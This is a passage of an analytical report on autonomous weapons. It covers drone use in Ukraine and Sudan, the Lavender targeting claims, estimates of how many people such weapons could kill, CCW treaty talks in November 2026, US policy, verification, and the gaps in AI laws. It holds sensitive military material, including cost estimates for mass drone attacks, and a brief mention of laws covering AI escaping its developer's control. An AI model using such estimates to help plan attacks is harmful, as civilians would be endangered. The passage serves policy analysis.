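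Jamming, one of the defences against drones, has also encouraged autonomy. It can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so armies now want drones that can finish an attack without the link. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes electronic warfare as one of the main reasons for developing autonomous systems in Ukraine. Scharre was right that jamming stops many drones, but it stops fewer of the autonomous ones he and Russell were arguing about.

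Armed groups have often used drones, but on a much smaller scale than in the film. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month. In January 2018, attackers sent 13 drones made of plywood and tape against two Russian bases in Syria. The Russian military said it had stopped them all without injuries, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of that claim.

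The best example of a large surprise attack came from a state. In June 2025, after about 18 months of preparation, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. This supports Scharre's doubts about terrorists, who would struggle to keep such an operation secret for so long. His confidence in state control looks weaker in Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army, has obtained long-range drones, reportedly from foreign backers. A government can hardly keep weapons from an armed group that another government is supplying.

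### What armies use in late 2026

Journalists often call a drone "AI-powered" without explaining what the software does. The important difference between these drones is how much the operator has decided before the drone attacks.

| Kind of drone | What the person decides | Examples | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | The target and the route | Most attack drones in Ukraine and Sudan | Very common |
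| Guides itself at the end | The target | Ukraine's Lupynis | A small share of all drones |
| Chooses its target | At most an area or a type of target | Israel's Harpy, reportedly Russia's V2U | Rare |

Some long-range drones don't belong in any of these rows. The basic version of Iran's Shahed-136 flies to coordinates entered before launch and does not recognise anything. Russia has fitted some Gerans, its version of the drone, with software that can steer them towards a target.

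Remotely piloted drones can kill many people without software that chooses targets. In September 2025, a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged Sudanese city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people. No public evidence shows that the drone chose its own target.

Drones that guide themselves over the last part of their flight have spread because they can still reach the target when the radio link fails. The Lupynis system takes over guidance for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes it, told NPR that its image-recognition software is very different from the AI in large data centres. He also said AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but he sells the drones and NPR gives no data to support the figure. Salon reports that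 in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator and still hit what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had already chosen the tank, so the drone was not an autonomous weapon as the term is used here.

The V2U, a Russian drone, is a stronger candidate. Ukrainian analysts found a small computer for running AI software in the wreckage of these drones, and variants from late 2025 no longer had equipment for communicating with an operator. If that is correct, nobody could have intervened after launch. But wreckage is better evidence of a drone's capabilities than of what it did on a particular flight. It may have flown to a preprogrammed location.

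Coverage of a strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how easily reports can exaggerate a weapon's autonomy. Tu.no, relaying the New York Times, reports that a small Russian drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that AI selected the final target. Salon reports that people chose the petrol station as the target area and software chose the exact point to hit. Katola (2026) makes a stronger claim in her headline, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. If Salon and Tu.no are right, people had chosen the place, and the victims died because the drone missed.

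Some experts who say full autonomy is still far off may be using a stricter definition. One of UNN's interviewees expects drones to need operators for years, but he also describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it searches for and identifies a target on its own. That drone would be an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because the machine selects the target. Activists at UN talks in November 2026 said that armed drones had struck independently in a few instances but were not yet in wide use, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

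The most famous alleged case is older and still disputed. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that in Libya the previous year, drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. Russell treats this as a real autonomous attack, but the panel did not explain how it knew the drones were operating without a pilot, and it did not say they had killed anyone in that mode. "Remotely engaged" could also describe a piloted attack. The manufacturer said the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though it had an interest in saying so. Based on the report, forces in Libya probably used the Kargu-2, but it is unclear whether it ever chose a target.

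Evidence about swarms has a similar gap. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* says Israel became the first state to use one in combat, in May 2021. Maas and colleagues say that Israel used swarms in Gaza to locate, identify and strike targets. Drones in a swarm can search together while a person still approves every strike, so the word "swarm" alone does not show who decided to strike.

### Lavender

Software can increase the scale of killing even if people fire every weapon. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner site Local Call published claims by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.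 They also said that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, and that the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Outsiders cannot verify either account, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not opened its records. In both accounts, software organised information about possible targets and people made the final decisions, but the accounts differ on how much checking those people did.

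If the officers are right, an error rate of 10% among 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people listed in error. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days, so human approval would hardly limit the number of attacks.

Lavender would not be an autonomous weapon on either account, because people approved the targets and carried out the strikes. A ban on weapons that select targets by themselves would not affect it. Yet the officers describe something close to what Russell fears, with targets selected so fast that the supply of weapons becomes the main limit on attacks. That limit was still substantial, because each attack needed an aircraft and a bomb. Cheap drones would loosen it too, so a system like Lavender could be most dangerous when combined with them.

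The hardest part of the case is deciding how much blame belongs to the software. Commanders chose how many civilian deaths to accept, and they could have set the same limit for a list analysts drew up by hand. But analysts would have taken much longer to find 37,000 names, and the delay would have given commanders more time to reconsider.

### How many people such weapons could kill

Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least a million people, in several regions of the world, within a few years. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe soon by themselves.

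Cost is one of several reasons given for thinking that autonomous weapons could be used to kill on a large scale. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who supports a ban, has suggested that a small lethal drone might cost $100. If half succeeded, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. He doubles this to $40 million to cover delivery. For comparison, an American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, not including the aircraft to carry it.

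Aguirre's result depends heavily on the success rate. If defences and faults cut it from 50% to 5%, the same attack would need two million drones and cost $400 million. A rich state could afford that, but it probably already has other ways to kill as many people. For a poorer state, drones might be attractive because they don't require uranium or plutonium, which are much harder to get.

Maas and colleagues also doubted that industry could make enough autonomous weapons to kill on a large scale. They cited a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, which the war in Ukraine has made obsolete. They also argued more generally that mass production would require a large industrial effort, which Russia and Ukraine have since made. The difficulty of making enough drones is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the danger from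 large states.

The war also shows that a million drones would kill fewer than a million people, because many are used only for surveillance and others miss, lose contact or hit vehicles and buildings. Most have a short range, so an attacker would have to bring them close to the victims. These limits make it very unlikely that a swarm will kill millions of people across several continents in the next few years. A massacre of thousands in one poorly defended city is much more plausible, and would be a large-scale disaster as this report uses the term.

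The most neglected danger may be governments using autonomous weapons against their own people. Maas and colleagues list repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. Weapons used at home would need less range, and the victims would have no air defence. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, mostly with simple weapons, but they had to recruit a very large number of killers. Russell points out that autonomous weapons cannot be bribed or moved by pleas for mercy. A government using them would also have to persuade fewer people to take part, although Rwanda shows that organisers can recruit enough killers without such weapons.

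Deaths could also add up over many smaller wars, if Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that governments will fight more readily when machines replace soldiers. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen offer some support for this, because the US carried out hundreds of them without sending large ground forces. Ukraine is a counterexample so far, since both armies have used millions of drones and still lost enormous numbers of soldiers.

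Russell doubts that robots could fight each other while people stay safe. If a battle between robots could end a war, he writes, states could settle wars "by playing tiddlywinks". He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. If he is right, a government that had lost only machines would have little reason to surrender, and its enemy would have a reason to attack its people.

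## Rules for autonomous weapons

It is already a war crime for a government to send drones to massacre civilians, whether people or software steer them. A new treaty could change which weapons states build and sell, and how much freedom commanders give those weapons in ordinary fighting. Most of the disagreement between states is about these two issues.

### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight a war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapons. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Harm is disproportionate if it is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. States that have joined the 1977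 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether they could use a new weapon lawfully, but they do these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

Software may be able to distinguish targets in simple settings, such as picking out warships on the open sea. Proportionality is much harder to judge, because military advantage depends on things the weapon's sensors cannot detect. Destroying a bridge may justify some risk to civilians when enemy tanks are about to cross it, but no risk an hour later if the tanks have gone another way.

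Supporters of the present law answer that the weapon does not have to make this judgment, because its user makes it before launch. That is reasonable if the weapon will strike soon and nearby, but the longer it searches for a target, the less its user knows about the conditions in which it will fire. Courts may also be unable to convict anyone if a weapon attacks a school bus, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge and the commander may have had good reason to trust the program.

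The US says nobody has shown that autonomous weapons need new legal limits, but the ICRC disagrees. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2022) points out that states created the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because general principles had not always prevented severe harm. The CCW is a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Mines are the best example, because general rules against indiscriminate attacks did not stop armies from laying mines that kept killing civilians for decades. This is a good reason to doubt that general rules are enough, though it doesn't settle which specific rules to add.

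### The two-tier proposal

The ICRC and many states want to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour the user cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions would limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and would require people to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. In Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), Cordula Droege, a director at the ICRC, says that letting machines target human beings crosses a moral line.

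The table applies the proposal to some real and imagined systems. A treaty's exact wording could change several of the answers.

| System | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone that searches a city for people of a certain description | Banned | It targets people |
| Weapon that keeps learning after its army deploys it | Probably banned | Its user cannot know what it will attack next month |
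| Harpy, which hunts radars | Restricted | It attacks objects, but more than two hours of searching a wide area may be too long |
| A ship's automatic missile defence | Restricted | It attacks missiles for a short time, near a crew that can stop it |
| Lupynis, which guides a drone for the last 500 metres | Not covered | A person has chosen the target |
| Lavender, the Israeli targeting database | Not covered | People approve the targets and carry out the strikes |

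The ban on targeting people would apply directly to the weapons in *Slaughterbots*. Armies would give up relatively little, since most of the autonomous weapons they have relied on for decades attack missiles, aircraft or radars. But the ban would be easy to evade, because an engineer can take software that recognises trucks and retrain it to recognise people.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to define. No weapon is perfectly predictable, and there is no agreed limit on how often a weapon may behave unexpectedly before the ban applies. The Patriot system would probably be allowed because it behaved predictably almost all the time, yet it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The useful part of the proposal for preventing such accidents is the requirement for supervision, provided that supervision means more than having a person at a console.

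### Human control or human judgment

Campaigners usually call for "meaningful human control", a phrase also used in the title of an ICRC statement from the week of the Geneva talks in November 2026. US policy instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US told other CCW states in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, and that people can exercise judgment over a weapon without controlling it by hand.

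Suppose a commander checks that a valley contains only enemy vehicles and sends in 20 drones, with no radio link, to destroy any tank they find there during the next hour. The commander has used judgment, so the plan could well meet the US standard. Many supporters of meaningful human control would object that nobody could call the drones back if refugees on tractors entered the valley after ten minutes. A radio link would help only if somebody was watching closely enough to notice the tractors.

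Some states hoped to settle the matter with the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom among its supporters, while Austria and Belgium preferred to add "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the US opposed the phrase. The US said the term was new and not a requirement of humanitarian law. Russia called it subjective and open to different interpretations. That is true, but the rule on proportionality is no less subjective, and armies have applied it for decades.

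The group of government experts that worked on the issue for the CCW finished its report on 4 September 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) says that US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The agreed text has milder provisions. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the official documents, it says that states should:

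- operate the weapons under responsible human command and control
- set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area
- be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

The text also says nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It leaves out both bans the ICRC wanted, although the ICRC says the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support.

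### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states review the treaty every five years, and the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Any of the 128 members can block a decision, because the CCW decides by consensus. The conference had to decide what the experts should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year, as campaigners had urged in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The US proposed spending five years on a voluntary instrument. 日本時事新聞 compares these plans with a slower proposal for a protocol and with the final decision.

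| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Slower protocol proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Voluntary instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that a clear majority backed the slower protocol proposal early in the week. By Friday night its supporters had given up the word "protocol", hoping to win over Russia and the US. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases,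 and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The experts now have two years to write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should put it into practice. In their 2028 report, they must also recommend whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The final document does not use the word "negotiations", although some newspapers described this as an agreement to open them, including ABC Color in *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

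The decision is a small step forward because the experts must now write the instrument itself, whereas their previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding result was "still open", according to Anews. But Russia or the US can block the text or the recommendation, so more drafting will achieve little unless at least one of these governments changes its mind.

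### Where the main military powers stand

Russia resisted hardest. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia's objections kept the conference from adopting an agenda or rules of procedure, and that diplomats said several formal meetings had to be cancelled as a result. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar earlier case, in which Russia refused to confirm the rules for that year's meeting unless they restricted observers. Løvold reports that in 2026 the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

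The US opposed binding rules but, according to diplomats, tried to find wording that everyone could accept. Israel also opposed binding rules, and has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can help armies obey it.

China's position is less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian, lists it with Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But it defines them so narrowly that it could support a protocol without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. Under its definition, a weapon is fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started.

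Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states supported or were willing to accept a protocol, but also that Britain, France and Germany, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, opposed a binding law. The two claims are hard to reconcile. These governments probably preferred a voluntary agreement but would not have blocked a protocol.

### Ways around the veto

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so Russia and the US cannot block its resolutions. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling on CCW members to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the US voted against, and China abstained.

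The CCW itself may offer a way to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any member can propose a new protocol. If a majority of members (currently at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. But states might then disagree over whether the conference also had to decide by consensus.

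States could also leave the CCW process, as they did over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, six parties asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*, but they did not get one. In February 2007, states meeting in Oslo committed to finishing a treaty by 2008, according to the *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, and they met the deadline. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were among the six in 2006 and among the seven in 2026, so they have experience with this route.

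The cluster munitions treaty also shows the main weakness of a treaty without the major powers, which is that it doesn't bind the states that stay out. Russia, China, Israel, the US and Ukraine never joined, and both sides have used cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022. Supporters of such treaties reply that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among states that don't join, and discourage companies and banks from dealing in it. That effect might be smaller for autonomous weapons, because many of the companies involved also sell drones and software that no treaty would ban.

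### US policy

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some kinds from this approval, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. It also requires realistic testing. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended; if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

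These requirements are similar to several restrictions in the two-tier proposal. The US accepts many of these limits as its own policy, and objects mainly to making them binding and to banning whole categories of weapon. But a policy is easier to change than a treaty, and the US changed several related policies in 2026.

In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carries its report. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisages a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI and holds them responsible for what happens. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or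 strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, which is partly about the future.

A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, but it is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has issued a new directive or, if so, whether it keeps the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

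The Pentagon has also reorganised itself to buy and use more of these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems who answers directly to the department's leadership. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that plans for the command to begin work by October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Many of the command's drones may have human pilots, but an organisation tasked with fielding unmanned weapons quickly will have little reason to favour slow reviews.

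### Limits that reduce accidents

Some restrictions would help even if nobody could agree on the meaning of human control. Limits on area and time are the most straightforward, because they cap the number of things a weapon can mistake for a target. Take the drone whose software mistakes buses for military trucks, again with invented numbers:

Expected mistakes = buses per square kilometre × square kilometres searched

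A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide searches 60 square kilometres in an hour. If there is one bus for every ten square kilometres, it will misidentify about six buses an hour.

| Limit | Area searched | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, anywhere | 60 km² | 6 |
| One hour, inside a 10 km² box | 10 km² | 1 |
| Five minutes, inside the same box | 5 km² | 0.5 |

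The calculation ignores buses that drive into the box, which would add a few mistakes. Neither limit requires better software or a radio link, so a timer is more dependable than a recall order, which an enemy can jam. But an enemy who learns the timer's setting can hide until the weapon switches itself off, which is one reason armies dislike fixed limits.

Rules on self-deactivation date back to at least 1907, when a treaty required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour of their user losing control of them. The CCW's mine protocol, as amended in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The 2026 elements contain no such numbers, and an engineer can't test whether a limit is "appropriate" the way they can test whether a mine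 meets the 30-day rule.

Testing can cover bad weather, jamming and decoys, but not a rival's secret software. An army also has to repeat the tests after each significant update, and drone makers in Ukraine update their software often.

Agreements between rivals could address some risks that testing cannot. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's passing ships. A similar rule could ban rivals' drones from pointing targeting radars at each other.

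A hotline could keep two governments from mistaking a local accident for the start of a war, though it is too slow to stop drones that are already exchanging fire. It also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Pledges about nuclear weapons

States have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the US pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Russia is not known to have made a similar pledge.

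The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. A president who orders a launch after a false warning from faulty software would still comply with it. It also does not cover an autonomous vessel that attacks a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The statement is still valuable because both governments would find it awkward to connect software directly to a launcher after promising not to. According to Antena 3, the US said that Xi and President Trump discussed human control of autonomous weapons in November 2026, but that discussion was not an agreement.

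### Verification

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missiles or chemical weapons because autonomy depends on software. Governments can count missiles from satellites, and inspectors can take samples at a chemical plant. But two drones can look identical when one waits for its pilot's approval to attack and the other attacks by itself. An inspector who examines the code cannot know what the army will install later, and few armies would show an inspector their code, since doing so would help an enemy defeat the weapon.

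Hardware gives ambiguous clues about whether a weapon chooses its own targets. A drone with no radio link, like the later versions of Russia's V2U, might not choose targets, and a drone with a link might be able to fight without it. These clues are more useful for deciding which weapons to investigate than for proving a violation.

Another approach is to verify individual attacks afterwards. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack. It could work like this:

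1. The control station records what the operator saw and when the operator approved the strike.
2. A computer calculates a hash of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record.
3. The army sends only the hash to an international body, so it reveals nothing about the attack.
4. If someone later alleges that the weapon acted alone, the army shows the record to inspectors, who calculate the hash again and compare the two.

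A match proves that nobody has changed the record since the army sent the hash, but not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the army recorded every attack. The system would also put most of the burden on states that already intend to comply, because a government hiding its autonomous attacks would not send any hashes.

A treaty can be useful even when compliance is hard to verify. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in violation of it. But states that comply gain a legal basis for objecting to others' weapons, and most of them have never tried to build any. A secret programme would matter more with autonomous weapons, because an army might gain a decisive advantage by installing a software update in minutes.

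### The military case against binding limits

The US argues in its working paper for the Geneva conference that states can revise a voluntary instrument as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. According to Actualno's *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре* (2026), which relays Newsweek, the paper also argues that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratify it. The US also says that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, so a ban could lead to more deaths.

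Definitions that diplomats write in 2028 may fit the weapons of 2035 badly, but a treaty can leave technical details to annexes that its members update. A ban on targeting people depends less on technology, so it should need less revision. The claim that autonomy protects civilians is plausible for a missile that can tell a tank from a bus, but much weaker for drones that target people, because people are harder to classify.

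Military planners also worry about missile salvos and jamming. The two-tier proposal allows for both, since it would permit supervised missile defence and would not cover drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen. It would prohibit few of the systems armies now say they need, though they may want more in future.

The most serious objection to limits on autonomous weapons is that rivals might not follow them. An army that limits its drones to ten minutes in a small area could lose to one that does not. 日本時事新聞 makes this point about Japan, whose neighbours Russia, China and North Korea might all stay out of a protocol that Japan had joined. Similar fears have already weakened the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave it.

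## Why AI policy centres on general AI, and what that leaves out

Financial regulators wrote most of the rules for trading programs, and states discuss autonomous weapons in arms-control talks. AI laws and agreements have added little on either subject, because most of them deal with large general-purpose models. Critics of this focus make three claims, often together: that AI laws leave out narrow systems, that talk of AGI draws attention away from these systems, and that nobody governs them. One of these claims can be true when the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

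### What AI laws and agreements cover

The table gives the scope of the best-known texts. Several use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a rough measure of its capability.

| Text | Main subject | Autonomous weapons | Trading programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Exclusively military systems are outside the Act | Only the model's developer has duties, if a firm trades with a general-purpose model |
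| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A fixed list of uses in eight areas | Exclusively military systems are outside the Act | Not on the list |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | AI that affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defence is outside the convention | No specific rule |
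| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Evidence about general-purpose AI | Only where general-purpose AI is involved | Only where general-purpose AI is involved |
| Company safety frameworks | Dangerous abilities of each company's most advanced models | No separate category | No separate category |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits at six technology companies | None reported | None reported |

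The binding texts apply to models and systems that companies already sell, and none of them regulates AGI as such. The claim that AI policy centres on AGI therefore describes the public debate more accurately than the law.

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these texts, but it doesn't apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The EU's reasons, in *Recital 24* (also reproduced by the firm), are that national security belongs to the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for defence. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same image classifier to an army and a port still has to consider the Act when it sells to the port. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, disputes are likely over the boundary between national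 security and public security, which the Act does cover.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models excludes most narrow systems by definition. To be covered, a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Extra duties apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is powerful enough for this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation if its impact is equivalent.

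A rough calculation shows how far a drone's image classifier falls below that threshold. Suppose the classifier needs 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture, and learning from a picture takes three times as many. If its makers train it on a million pictures, 100 times each:

Training operations = 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10⁶ × 100 = 3 × 10¹⁸

That is about one three-millionth of 10²⁵. The program that sold E-mini futures in 2010 needed no training. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, another law firm's copy of the Act, lists major accidents and disruption of critical sectors among systemic risks. A runaway trading program could disrupt a critical sector, but Chapter V would apply only if a general-purpose model were involved.

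The Act's list of high-risk uses, by contrast, depends on a system's purpose rather than its capability. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes systems for road traffic and for supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A tiny program that keeps gas pressure within safe limits could therefore be high-risk, so AI law does not ignore narrow AI.

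The list is exhaustive and does not include trading. The Commission can add uses only through a formal amending procedure. The finance entries are meant to protect individuals, so they cover software that rates a person's credit but not software that rates only companies. A market crash could cost individuals and companies far more than an unfair credit score.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models also took effect first, in August 2025. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the EU has postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

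California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An accident with autonomous weapons could easily be that large. But the law covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and only harm caused in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping the developer's control. Losing $2 billion through bad but honest trades would probably not count as any of these. The law also exempts lawful activities of the federal government.

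Company frameworks have a similar gap. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a threshold that a war or a banking crisis could exceed. Its main categories were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. These categories make sense for a company checking its own models, but they don't cover all the ways AI could cause a disaster.

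AI laws therefore largely leave out autonomous weapons. The main AI texts also have no specific rules for algorithmic trading, though financial law partly fills that gap.

### Whether AGI distracts people

Turchin and Denkenberger complained that the debate clustered around two extremes, with most discussion about either mild harms such as unemployment or human extinction by a superintelligent machine. They called some of the risks in between "orphaned" because earlier writers had described them but current researchers no longer did. They blamed this neglect on fashion and on conflict between groups of researchers. The neglected cases they listed included accidents in critical infrastructure, a wrong command to a robotic army, and computer viruses with some AI.

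They also thought that methods for controlling a superintelligent AI would probably not work on narrow systems, which depend mainly on people. If so, solving the AGI problem would not remove the dangers of badly used narrow AI. But their claim about neglect was an impression, not backed by any count of papers or funding. They also doubted that a virus attacking only one kind of system could cause extinction, which is a good reason for researchers concerned only with extinction to spend less time on it.

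In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest case that the AGI debate does harm. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so making extinction a global priority must take attention from something else. They think a flawed, fairly unintelligent AI in a nuclear weapons system is more likely to cause mass death by accident than a superintelligence is, and point out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* simply followed rules on a tape.

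Fear of AGI can also draw attention away from other AI risks by making them less believable, rather than by competing with them. Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, observes that because doom sounds like science fiction, many reasonable researchers also dismiss risks that may be only a few years away. Transformer similarly argues that AGI is such a high and poorly defined bar that sceptics can feel safe ignoring every AI catastrophe until someone reaches it.

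Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how talk of existential risk from AI affects the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes, for example by how likely they were and how much they would matter.

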